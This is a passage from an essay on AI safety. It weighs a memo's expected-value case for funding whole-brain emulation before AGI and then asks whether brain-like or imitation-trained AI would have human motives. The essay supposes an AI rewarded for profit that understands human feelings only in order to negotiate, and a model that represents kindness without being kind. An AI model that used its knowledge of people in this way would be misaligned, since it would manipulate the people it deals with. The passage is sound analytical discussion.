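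The memo's author concedes that emulations could be valuable if the world stopped developing more advanced AI. The author assumes that people would then need a year to build an emulation, and that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the work by about nine days. Those days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during them, which the author puts at 0.3 per cent. There is a guessed 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to a moratorium and that emulations are useful, and in that case having them might cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. Together these give

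0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe.

The 1 per cent is the easiest number to dispute. Someone who put it at 20 per cent would get 60 chances in a million. But the calculation is about money spent *before* AGI. If governments did impose a moratorium, the same assumptions would make emulation a serious option, because a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is very large.

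### Whether a brain-like AI would have human motives

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the cortex's rewards come from innate drives outside it. This suggests that an AI whose learning resembled the cortex's would not necessarily want what people want.

Two machines could have exact copies of the cortex's learning algorithm but different rewards. One might be rewarded for profit, and the other by signals like those that make people enjoy company and feel guilt. Both would learn what upsets people, because that knowledge is useful either way. The machine rewarded for profit might use it only to negotiate, while the other would have some reason to care whether people were upset.

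The same applies to artificial networks that match brain recordings. A close match to the visual cortex or the brain's language network is evidence about how the artificial network represents things, not about what it will pursue. Researchers would need to look separately for anything like social drives.

Language models complicate this because they have no hypothalamus but learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They already have a rich model of human values, according to the memo. A system trained to imitate people may therefore behave more like a person than a brain-like AI whose reward was written by programmers. But a model can represent kindness without being kind, just as a fraudster can understand his victims without caring about them. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, training a fairly accurate imitation of a person is also much easier than training a system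 that responds to new situations for the reasons a person would.

Eth's J-shaped curve treats resemblance to the brain as a single quantity. If Byrnes is right, safety depends heavily on which part of the brain the builders copy. A machine with a rough version of the cortex and accurate social drives could be safer than one with a perfect cortex and no such drives. The builders of the first machine would still have to give it the right experiences, because people with normal drives can grow up to be cruel.
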